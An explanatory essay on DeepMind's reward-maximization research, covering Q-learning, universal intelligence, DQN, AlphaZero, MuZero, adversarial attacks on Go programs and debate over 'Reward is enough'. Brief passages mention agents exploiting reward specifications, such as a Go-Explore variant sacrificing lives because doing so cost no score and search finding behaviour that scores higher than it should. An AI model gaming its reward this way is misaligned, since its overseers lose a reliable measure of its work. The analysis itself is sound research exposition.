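# Reward-maximizing agents as Google DeepMind's research vision of general intelligence

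## What is a reward-maximizing agent, and why did DeepMind start from it?

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial intelligence laboratory. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it as DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and it took its present name in 2023. Its aim from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI). Hassabis, who runs the laboratory, uses AGI to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, a definition he repeated in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a published conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika.

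DeepMind became known for its work in reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. In 2021, some of its leading researchers argued that maximizing reward is enough for general intelligence. In 2025, they argued that AI must now learn mainly from its own experience and rely less on what people have written.

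### The loop

In this field, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that affect what it observes next. At each step, the agent receives an observation and a reward from the environment, then takes an action.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the loop with a guessing game. Somebody tosses two coins, and before they settle the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess pays a dollar and a wrong one pays nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time and each of the other results a quarter of the time, so the agent should always guess one. If the coins are bent, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

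Whoever designs the reward sets the agent's goal, so nobody has to explain the goal to the agent. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal. In a narrow sense a dog always has the same goal, to get more treats, but a trainer who controls what earns a treat can get it to do all sorts of tricks.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess whatever has come up most often so far". A good policy brings a high return, which is the sum of future rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every cycle. Another spends 80 cycles trying things out, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 and the second has 36, but the second catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that. The designer has to choose which agent counts as better.

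That depends on how much later rewards count. They are usually weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward *i* steps away is multiplied by γ^*i*. At γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps ahead is worth 0.7 × 0.95^10, or about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.004. Legg and Hutter put the effective horizon of such an agent at 1/(1 − γ), here 20 steps. At this γ, the patient agent does much worse than the other, with a discounted average of about 0.21 per cycle against 0.9. With the same two agents and γ = 0.999, the patient one does better, 0.94 to 0.9.

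A value function estimates the return to expect from a situation, or from taking a particular action in it. The agent needs this estimate because the next reward alone is often a bad basis for choosing an action. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward in each cycle and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the following cycle earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that cycle. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, unless it climbs by accident.

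An agent has to explore, because if it always takes the action that looks best, it never finds out whether another was better. Legg and Hutter give their simplest learner a crude way to do this: 90% of the time it takes the action with the highest estimated reward, and 10% of the time it acts at random. The random actions sacrifice immediate reward for information the agent can use later. They continue to reduce its reward even when there is little left to learn, which is why balancing exploration against earning reward is a persistent problem in the field.

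### One step of learning

How does experience turn into better estimates? Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is simple enough to follow by hand. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a. The number estimates the return if the agent takes action a in situation s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each action the agent corrects it:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

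Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the situation it landed in, and the "max" term is the value of the best action available there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Say the old value is 2. The agent acts, receives a reward of 1, and lands in a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 5. With a discount of 0.9, the target, a new estimate of what the first action was worth, is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The old value is 3.5 below the target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent closes a tenth of that gap, so the new value is 2 + 0.35 = 2.35. A second identical experience would raise it to 2.665.

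The method moves the estimate only part of the way to 5.5, because the reward may have been luck and the 5 is itself only an estimate. Correcting one estimate with another lets the method cope with rewards that come late. If a game gives a reward only at the end, the value of the last move rises first, then that of the move before it, and over many games the correction reaches the opening.

Nobody told this agent what the right action was. In supervised learning, the learner gets examples with answers attached, such as photographs with labels or Go positions with the move that a strong player chose, and training pushes its output towards those answers. This is often much easier than learning from reward, because each example contains the right answer, whereas a reward only grades whatever the agent tried. The drawback is that the learner takes over the teacher's goal and the teacher's mistakes.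 *Reward is Enough*, a set of lecture slides from McGill University, makes the point about the goal, stating that supervised learning addresses the teacher's environment and goal.

A system can use both. Hassabis told Sadler and Regan in *Demis Hassabis, DeepMind and AI* that in the first version of DeepMind's Go program, one network learned to predict strong players' moves and another learned through experience to estimate the chance of winning.

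### Can every goal be a reward?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, put forward the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", as Bowling, Martin and colleagues quote him in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, can be well thought of as maximizing the expected total of a single number received at each step. On a DeepMind research page, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Precup and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017, and add that researchers often assume something of the kind.

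The hypothesis is demanding because it requires a single number. A delivery robot should be fast and should not hit anyone. To combine both into one reward, somebody must decide how many minutes saved would offset a collision, and it is far from obvious that people's goals always determine an answer. The hypothesis is disputed. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that some natural tasks cannot be expressed with a reward of the standard kind, while Bowling and colleagues set out the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

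The 2021 claim that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward is separate from the claim that goals can be expressed as rewards, and either could be true without the other. For example, the goal of proving theorems is easy to express as a reward of one point per valid proof. But an agent that begins by typing symbols at random may never earn that point, so stating the goal well doesn't guarantee an intelligent system. Conversely, maximizing reward in a rich enough world might well produce intelligence even if a few awkward goals can't be expressed as rewards.

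### Intelligence as a score

Legg tied intelligence to reward in *Universal Intelligence*, which he wrote with Marcus Hutter three years before DeepMind existed. He was working at IDSIA, a research institute in Switzerland, so the paper states the view of two academics, not company policy. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that both men have since been senior researchers at Google DeepMind.

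The two surveyed some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and drew one sentence out of them: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Then they turned the sentence into an equation:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The left side, upsilon of π, is the intelligence of agent π. Each μ is one environment, such as a maze, a card game or the coin-guessing game. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. This limit keeps every return finite, so the formula needs no discount factor. V is the return that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total, and every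 extra bit of program halves it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 has a weight of about a millionth.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so some must count more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Legg and Hutter take this to show that a preference for simple explanations is part of intelligence, and their weights favour agents that have it.

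*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede a related technical worry, that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. For any given pair of languages, the difference never exceeds a fixed number of bits, but that can be enough to change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect the choice of language to matter little for highly capable agents, provided the language is simple.

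The agent enters the formula only through V. Memory, language and planning have no terms of their own and count only as far as they bring in reward, so an agent could know a great deal and still score zero. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional" and judge an agent by its performance, not by what goes on inside it. On their account, intelligence is therefore a matter of achieving goals. The environments supply those goals, and the equation does not assess whether they are worthwhile.

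The resulting ranking depends mostly on generality. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. The crude learner that takes 10% of its actions at random outranks it. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, ranks highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

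Nobody can build AIXI or compute Υ. Υ depends on K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to run all the shorter ones to see what they do, but some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify which. K can therefore only be approximated from above, by finding shorter programs without knowing whether one has reached the shortest.

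After Legg had moved to DeepMind, he and Veness tried to approximate the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a toy language with eight basic symbols, used each program as a small environment, and averaged the rewards that an agent collected. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so shorter programs automatically get more weight. They discarded any program that ran past 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero. This test can be run in practice, but it still depends on the choice of toy language.

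### Why games

Those random programs were, in effect, tiny meaningless games. For its main research DeepMind turned to real ones.

Hassabis played serious chess from the age of four, wrote an Othello program in his early teens and got his first job at 16 with a games developer, where he helped to design *Theme Park*. But his stated reasons for using games to develop AI are practical. Hassabis (2025) called games "the perfect proving ground" for AI systems in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with AI*, a lecture at Cambridge.

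One reason to use simulated games is that an agent learning by trial and error makes an enormous number of mistakes, and in a game they do almost no harm. A robot that learned to walk this way would repeatedly damage its legs. In Fast Company Middle East (2026), Hassabis describes the same advantage for people, who can practise something important many times in a setting that is "serious, but not serious".

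Games also have a score, so the designer doesn't have to devise a reward. In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis listed what makes a problem suitable for present AI techniques: a vast space of possible solutions, enough data or a simulator, and a clear objective to maximize or minimize. He said the objective in games is to win or to maximize the score.

Games are also numerous and varied, so a laboratory that wants general methods can test the same learning program on one game after another. DeepMind did this with Atari video games, where the program's only instruction was to maximize the score. In his lecture, Hassabis contrasted such learning systems with Deep Blue, whose programmers had put the solution in beforehand and which could not deal with the unexpected. Legg and Hutter judged Deep Blue in much the same way. A varied collection of games looks rather like a small, hand-picked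 sample of their set E, and they note that an artificial game such as chess naturally meets the condition on total reward. Legg plausibly favoured games for this reason, but that is a guess.

Hassabis saw games as a testbed for algorithms and a way to find out how far they would scale. The aim was "not just to beat games", he said in the week of the Go match against Lee Sedol (Fortune, 2016). But the features that make games convenient are unusual. Outside games, somebody has to decide what should count as the score, there may be no simulator, and a bad move can do real damage. Hassabis's criteria select problems that already have an objective and a source of experience, so success on them is weaker evidence that the approach will work on other problems.

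## What did the game-playing systems from Atari to MuZero show?

The usual account is roughly right that each of DeepMind's game-playing programs needed less from people than the one before, but AlphaGo was an exception. The first program, which learned Atari games in 2013, never saw a person play. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, began by imitating human games, and DeepMind did not have a Go program that learned without them until 2017.

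### Atari from the screen

The Atari program is called DQN, for deep Q-network. Q-learning's table of estimates is useless for a video game because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. DQN replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights, which takes a screen as input and outputs an estimated return for each action. Similar screens tend to get similar estimates, so the network can handle new screens.

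Earlier attempts to combine reinforcement learning with neural networks had mixed results. In the early 1990s, the backgammon program TD-Gammon reached a superhuman level using a neural network and self-play, improving by playing against itself. Similar attempts in chess and Go were less successful, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Others had shown that Q-learning with a neural network could diverge, meaning that its estimates drift and never settle. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, got the combination to work on seven games.

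Earlier Atari learners relied on hand-designed features. Some subtracted the background from the image and gave each of the 128 colours its own input channel, which often effectively labels the objects, since many games draw each kind of object in its own colour. DQN received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and had to learn to detect objects itself. Its reward was the change in the score. During training, the team set every gain to +1 and every loss to −1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring scales. The only setting they changed between games was how often the program acted. It normally chose an action every fourth frame, but in *Space Invaders* it chose one every third, because the blinking lasers were invisible at the normal rate.

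DQN stores its last million frames of experience in a replay memory and learns from small random batches that mix old experience with new. This addresses two problems with learning from frames in order. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so the network would train repeatedly on almost the same data. The agent's behaviour also determines what data it collects. If its current estimates favour moving left, most of its new experience comes from the left of the screen, which can reinforce errors in those estimates. According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched the memory off.

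The 2015 version of DQN added a second device, the target network. The Q-learning target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), includes one of the program's own estimates. Correcting one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged, but raising a network's estimate for one screen usually raises its estimate for the next, because the two screens look alike. This raises the target too, and the estimate and target can keep rising together indefinitely. DQN therefore computes its targets from an older copy of the network, which it updates only at intervals. Between updates the targets stay fixed, much like the answers in supervised learning.

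The 2013 scores show where this worked. The human figure is an expert player's median after about two hours with each game.

| Game | Random play | DQN, average | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

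DQN beat the human expert in *Breakout*, *Enduro* and *Pong*. It was far behind in *Q\*bert*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*, which Mnih and colleagues said was because these games require a strategy that extends over a long time. *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published in *Nature* in 2015, compared DQN with a professional games tester on 49 games. DQN reached more than 75% of the tester's score in 29 of them.

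The learning method was general, but DeepMind trained a new network for every game. As the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on one game could not play another well.

### AlphaGo and move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. There are far too many possible continuations for a program to examine them all, so it needs a way to tell which moves to examine and which positions are good.

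AlphaGo used separate neural networks to narrow down the moves to consider and to evaluate positions. Its policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved by reinforcement learning. Its value network learned to predict the winner of games that the policy network played against itself. During a match, a tree search (a program that looks ahead through possible sequences of moves) used the policy network to pick out plausible moves. It evaluated the resulting positions using both the value network and the results of quick, rough games played from them to the end. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

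In the second game against Lee, which AlphaGo won, its 37th move pressed on one of his stones from the fifth line in from the edge. Professional players commenting on the game at first thought this was a mistake, because stones that far in were conventionally believed to give the opponent too much territory between them and the edge. DeepMind put the probability of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

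AlphaGo had learned that probability from human games, and it was correct that people hardly ever play such a move. The move was a "discovery" in the sense that AlphaGo played it anyway, because its search rated the resulting positions above those that the usual moves led to. It could depart from its human examples because it had a separate standard, its own prediction of who would win, which it had learned from the results of self-play.

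Winning one game doesn't prove that move 37 was the best available. The version of AlphaGo that played it was first trained on human games, so the move is evidence that a system can discover moves beyond human play, but not that it can do so without human data.

### Go without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in 2017, provided the evidence for discovery without human data. It described AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and learned from random play. In three days the system played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0.

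The 100–0 result overstates the harm done by human examples, because the two programs differed in other ways. AlphaGo Zero used a newer type of network, which the team found added over 600 Elo points, and merged the policy and value networks into one, which added around 600 more. These are very large effects, since a 200-point gap corresponds to winning 75% of the time.

Two further comparisons better isolate the effect of human data, and they show at least that human games no longer helped in Go. In the first, the team trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The second was with AlphaGo Master, which shared AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and design but used human games and hand-built features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version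 of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days on 29 million self-play games, beat Master 89–11.

AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know about Go. It found standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured variations that nobody had known. Human beginners are taught early about ladders, zigzag captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

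### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaGo Zero still used some tricks specific to Go. A Go position means the same thing when it is rotated or mirrored, so the team had used each position in all eight orientations. This doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forward. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, later in 2017) dropped such tricks and applied one algorithm, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Science* published a later version in 2018.

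AlphaZero has one network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, **p**, and a value, v, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. At first the network's weights are random, so both outputs are useless.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a search of 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a new one, which the network then evaluates. At each point along the way the search follows the move with the highest score:

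$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N}$$

Q is the average value of the positions reached so far after that move, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and N_total is the number that have tried any move from the same position. The constant c is about 1.25. The search tries moves that the network favours early on, but the second term shrinks as a move accumulates visits, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

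Suppose there are two legal moves and, for simplicity, that Q is the chance of winning, from 0 to 1. The network gives move A a probability of 0.9 and move B a probability of 0.1. After 100 simulations, the search has tried A 80 times with an average value of 0.50, and B 20 times with an average of 0.60. A scores 0.50 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 10/81, or about 0.64. B scores 0.60 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 10/21, or about 0.66. The next simulation therefore goes to B, even though the network gave it a much lower probability. By the end, B might have 600 of the 800 visits and A 200.

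AlphaZero turns these visit counts into probabilities, here 0.75 for B and 0.25 for A, and picks its move accordingly. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the result, z. Then it trains the network to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, the error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term pulls the network's move probabilities, **p**, towards those of the search, **π**. In the example it is about 1.75, and it would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term penalizes large weights θ, and its c is a separate constant.

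So the network learns to produce immediately what previously took 800 simulations, and the next search can look further ahead because it starts from better guesses. This learning depends on z, the result of the finished game, which is independent of the network's own evaluations. Without it, two copies of a bad network could keep making the same mistaken evaluations indefinitely. Search still improves play after training. The large AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move its network rated highest.

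AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, with a separate network for each. Silver and colleagues then tested it in 100-game matches. It won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation people had designed and tuned over years. It won 90, drew 2 and lost 8 against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Stockfish examined 70 million chess positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero's roughly 80,000, so what AlphaZero's network had learned made up for its slower search.

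The chess margin depends somewhat on the match conditions. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already analysed, and it had a fixed minute per move, so it couldn't spend longer on hard decisions. Still, AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games after teaching itself chess in nine hours.

### MuZero and the missing rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules during its search, because it relied on a perfect simulator to supply the position that followed each move it tried. Such a simulator is easy to write for chess, but in most real situations nobody can specify exactly what an action will lead to.

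*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019; published in *Nature* in 2020) presented MuZero, which learns a world model to use in place of a game's rules. The model predicts what the agent's actions will lead to. One part converts the agent's observations into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and reward. A third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. MuZero can then run its search entirely inside the model.

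Nothing requires the hidden state to look like a board. Earlier world models often tried to predict the next screen in full, and spent much of their capacity on details that make no difference to the player. MuZero's model has to get only three things right: the reward, the value and the policy. To train it, the team took stretches of real play, fed the actual actions into the model for five steps, and compared its predictions with what had happened:

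$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\, E_{\text{reward}}(k) + E_{\text{value}}(k) + E_{\text{policy}}(k) \,\right] + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Each E is the error in one of the model's predictions k steps ahead, and the last term again discourages large weights. The predicted reward should match the actual reward, and the predicted policy should match the policy produced by the search at that point. The target for the value is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the reward from the next ten steps plus an estimate of all later reward, with a discount of 0.997 per step. By Legg and Hutter's formula, this discount gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 22 seconds of play at four frames per step.

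MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and was slightly stronger in Go. When the team let it search for about ten seconds per Go move, a hundred times as long as in training, it kept improving just as AlphaZero did with the real rules. In Atari, extra search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, possibly because the model was less accurate there.

MuZero worked "without the rules" only inside its search. The environment still supplied the legal moves in the actual position, enforced the rules in every training game and determined the winner. The model also could not represent chance. Schrittwieser and colleagues left that extension for future work, and the method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

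MuZero also set a record on the standard collection of 57 Atari games. Researchers usually report such results on a scale where random play counts as 0% and a human tester as 100%. In *Breakout*, a random player scores 1.72, the human tester 30.47 and MuZero 864, or 2,999% on this scale. MuZero's median across the 57 games was 2,041%, but it did worse than the tester in six of them, including *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it scored 0 and the tester 4,753.

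### Montezuma's Revenge

DQN had also scored 0 in this game, after 200 million frames of training. The player controls an explorer in an underground pyramid. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists the steps needed to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, descend another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. A program that explores by occasionally pressing a random button will practically never do all this in order. If it never gets a reward, it has no basis for estimating that one action is better than another.

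One remedy was to reintroduce human input. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) started its agent from points that human players had reached, so that some rewards were close by. Other researchers used no human input and gave the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

*Go-Explore* (2019), by a team at Uber, solved the problem more thoroughly. The algorithm records the places it has reached, returns to one, and explores from there, so it doesn't have to repeat the whole journey by luck. A second phase trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably. Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points with no knowledge of the game, and 666,474 when its designers gave it some, such as the explorer's position. *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that a later version scored well above the human record of 1.2 million. One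 variant learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards, since losing a life didn't lower its score.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 games, using a controller that adjusted how much the agent explored and how far ahead it looked. So reward-maximizing agents can solve *Montezuma's Revenge* without human examples, but developing them took seven years from the first DQN paper and a good deal of human thought about exploration. The original Go-Explore also returned to earlier places by restoring a saved game state, which a robot can't do in the real world.

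### StarCraft and human replays

Exploration is even harder in *StarCraft II*, a game in which two players build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. The benefit of an early choice of building may appear only many minutes later, and random play almost never produces a sensible plan. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2019, reached the game's Grandmaster league, but it relied on human play throughout.

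AlphaStar first learned to imitate a large collection of human replays. Reinforcement learning then improved it, with a penalty for deviating too far from the human-like policy and rewards for following strategies sampled from human games. DeepMind had gone back to human data for a harder game, two years after AlphaGo Zero learned Go through self-play alone. The success of self-play in Go does not automatically carry over, even to another game with a clear winner.

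AlphaStar's designers also distrusted plain self-play. An agent that trains only against its latest copy may forget how to beat older strategies, or never face the ones that would defeat it. The designers therefore trained a league of agents, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go programs turned out to have weaknesses of this sort. KataGo is a freely available, superhuman program that learned by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to beat KataGo. The opponent isn't especially good at Go. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring, and KataGo does not recognise the danger until it is too late.

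More search does little to stop the attack, which can succeed even when KataGo runs 10 million simulations per move, compared with the 800 AlphaZero used in training. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the technique and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the updated program. After another round of defensive training, a new variant of the attacker won 56% against a KataGo that searched 65,536 simulations per move. These rates are lower than those against the undefended program, so the training helped, but a human player would handle these positions easily.

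Nobody has published such a test on AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released. But they learned in much the same way, and the attack worked on several programs, so it would be surprising if they were immune. Self-play trains an agent on the positions that it and its copies tend to reach. The agent can play very well in those and still play badly in positions that a player of its own kind would never create, so "superhuman" here means that the program beats people who play normally.

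### What every success relied on

All these programs learned in a simulator. An Atari emulator or a Go program can start a new game at any moment and run many games at once, so DeepMind could train them on huge amounts of play. AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips, and MuZero's best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play. The human expert in the first DQN paper had about two hours on each game. A version of MuZero that used only 200 million frames per game reached a median score of 731%, but that is still over a month of play.

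The game-playing systems also had an exact reward. The score in an Atari game is the goal by definition, and the rules of Go determine the winner without human judgment. AlphaZero could therefore play 44 million games of chess with nobody checking them. That much practice would be risky with an approximate reward, because a program that searches widely for high scores is likely to find behavior that scores higher than it should. AlphaProof, DeepMind's later system for proving theorems, kept an exact test by using software that checks proofs.

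MuZero went furthest towards doing without the simulator, but it removed the simulator only from planning. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped it would lead to applications to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator, but all their experiments used games that could supply unlimited practice and a correct score.

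## What does "Reward is enough" claim, and does its argument hold?

AlphaZero learned from a single reward, the result of each game, and in the process picked up openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go programmers had treated as separate problems. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposed that intelligence in general might work this way. All four worked at DeepMind, and Silver was first author of the AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers, but they presented the idea as their own hypothesis, not as company policy.

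"Reward is enough" hypothesises that intelligence, including all the abilities it includes, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent perceives, remembers, plans and talks because doing so brings it more reward.

### One reward, many abilities

The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose only reward is to be less hungry. To get that reward in a real wood, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places months later. It may also have to bluff about where the nuts are so that other animals don't steal them. The squirrel doesn't need separate goals for perception, memory and social skill, because all three help it avoid hunger.

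A kitchen robot might likewise have a single reward for cleanliness, which a person checks from time to time. The robot would need to recognize a dirty pan under other dishes. It could also do better by following conversation, which may reveal that a mess is coming, and by persuading children to make less mess.

"Reward is enough" argues that the abilities associated with intelligence would arise from a reward that has nothing obvious to do with them, and that many different rewards would do. This is a stronger claim than that any behaviour can be produced by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence. Suppose an agent gets one point for every round pebble it collects. It would start by learning to recognize pebbles and find beaches. To collect more, it might study the tides, persuade people to help, build machines, and eventually set up a pebble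 company.

"Reward is enough" discusses several abilities in turn. On perception, it points out that the consequences of an error depend on what the agent is doing. Failing to recognize a crocodile, for example, has different consequences for an animal that is swimming and one that is walking. Looking also takes time and energy, because the animal has to turn its head. A system that learns from labelled photographs is usually trained just to make few errors, whereas a reward-maximizing agent would learn which errors to avoid and when a second look is worthwhile.

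In its account of social intelligence, "Reward is enough" treats other agents as part of the environment. Game theorists often look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, that means playing each option a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. But if an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A reward-maximizing agent would learn to exploit this habit, and would have to change its strategy again if the opponent adapted.

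"Reward is enough" treats language as a way of affecting other agents. A warning helps the listener avoid harm, and a salesperson chooses words that sell. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that systems trained to predict text had already made great progress, but they doubt that prediction alone would give an agent the full use of language, because a speaker has purposes and meets situations that no collection of texts covers. The success of language models doesn't refute their hypothesis, since reward could be enough to produce language ability even if other methods can produce it too.

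"Reward is enough" treats general intelligence in much the same way. Legg and Hutter had measured it by adding up an agent's performance over a huge range of environments. Silver and colleagues think one environment would be enough if it were as varied as the natural world. An animal that wants only to eat and reproduce still has to forage, fight, flee and adapt to injury or drought, so one overall goal contains many smaller ones.

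"Reward is enough" makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an agent could not maximize reward in a rich environment without the abilities associated with intelligence. The second is that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in such an environment would acquire those abilities in practice. The first claim could be true even if no agent ever learned them.

### Is the demand claim true by definition?

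Silver and colleagues write that in complex environments "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". This is true by definition if the environment demands those abilities, meaning that no agent can get the maximum reward without them.

Herbert Roitblat, a data scientist and the author of *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, made this objection in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021). In his reading, the argument defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measures success by reward, and then explains intelligence by reward maximization. He compares this to a Molière character's explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

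Roitblat is right about the definitions, but the demand claim also implies something that could turn out false, which is that satisfying something as simple as hunger in the natural world requires memory, planning and social skill. A squirrel that lives beside a feeder that is always full, for example, needs very little of any of these to satisfy its hunger. The pebble collector is different because it can always use another pebble. So the choice of reward may matter more than Silver and colleagues suggest when they say the path to general intelligence may be "quite robust" to it.

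Bacteria are another difficult case because they reproduce very successfully in the same world as people, without language or planning. Silver and colleagues could answer that a bacterium may be doing about as well as a bacterium can, since their definition of an agent includes the limits of its machinery. But then whether maximizing reward demands abilities such as language depends on what the agent is capable of, as well as on its reward and surroundings. A lecturer at McGill University suggested that "Interaction + Goals are enough" was perhaps a better title, and added that most environments in reinforcement learning research are "definitely NOT rich enough".

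Another worry is that no observation could count against the claim. In TechTalks' *DeepMind scientists* (2021), the neuroscientist and philosopher Patricia Churchland called the article a possible milestone but thought it neglected attachment. Mammals and birds run great risks to protect their young, which is hard to explain if each animal maximizes only its own gain. Churchland suggested extending the reward to "me-and-mine", and thought the hypothesis could easily absorb this. It could, but partly because the choice of reward is so unrestricted that if a behaviour doesn't fit one reward, somebody can usually find another that it fits.

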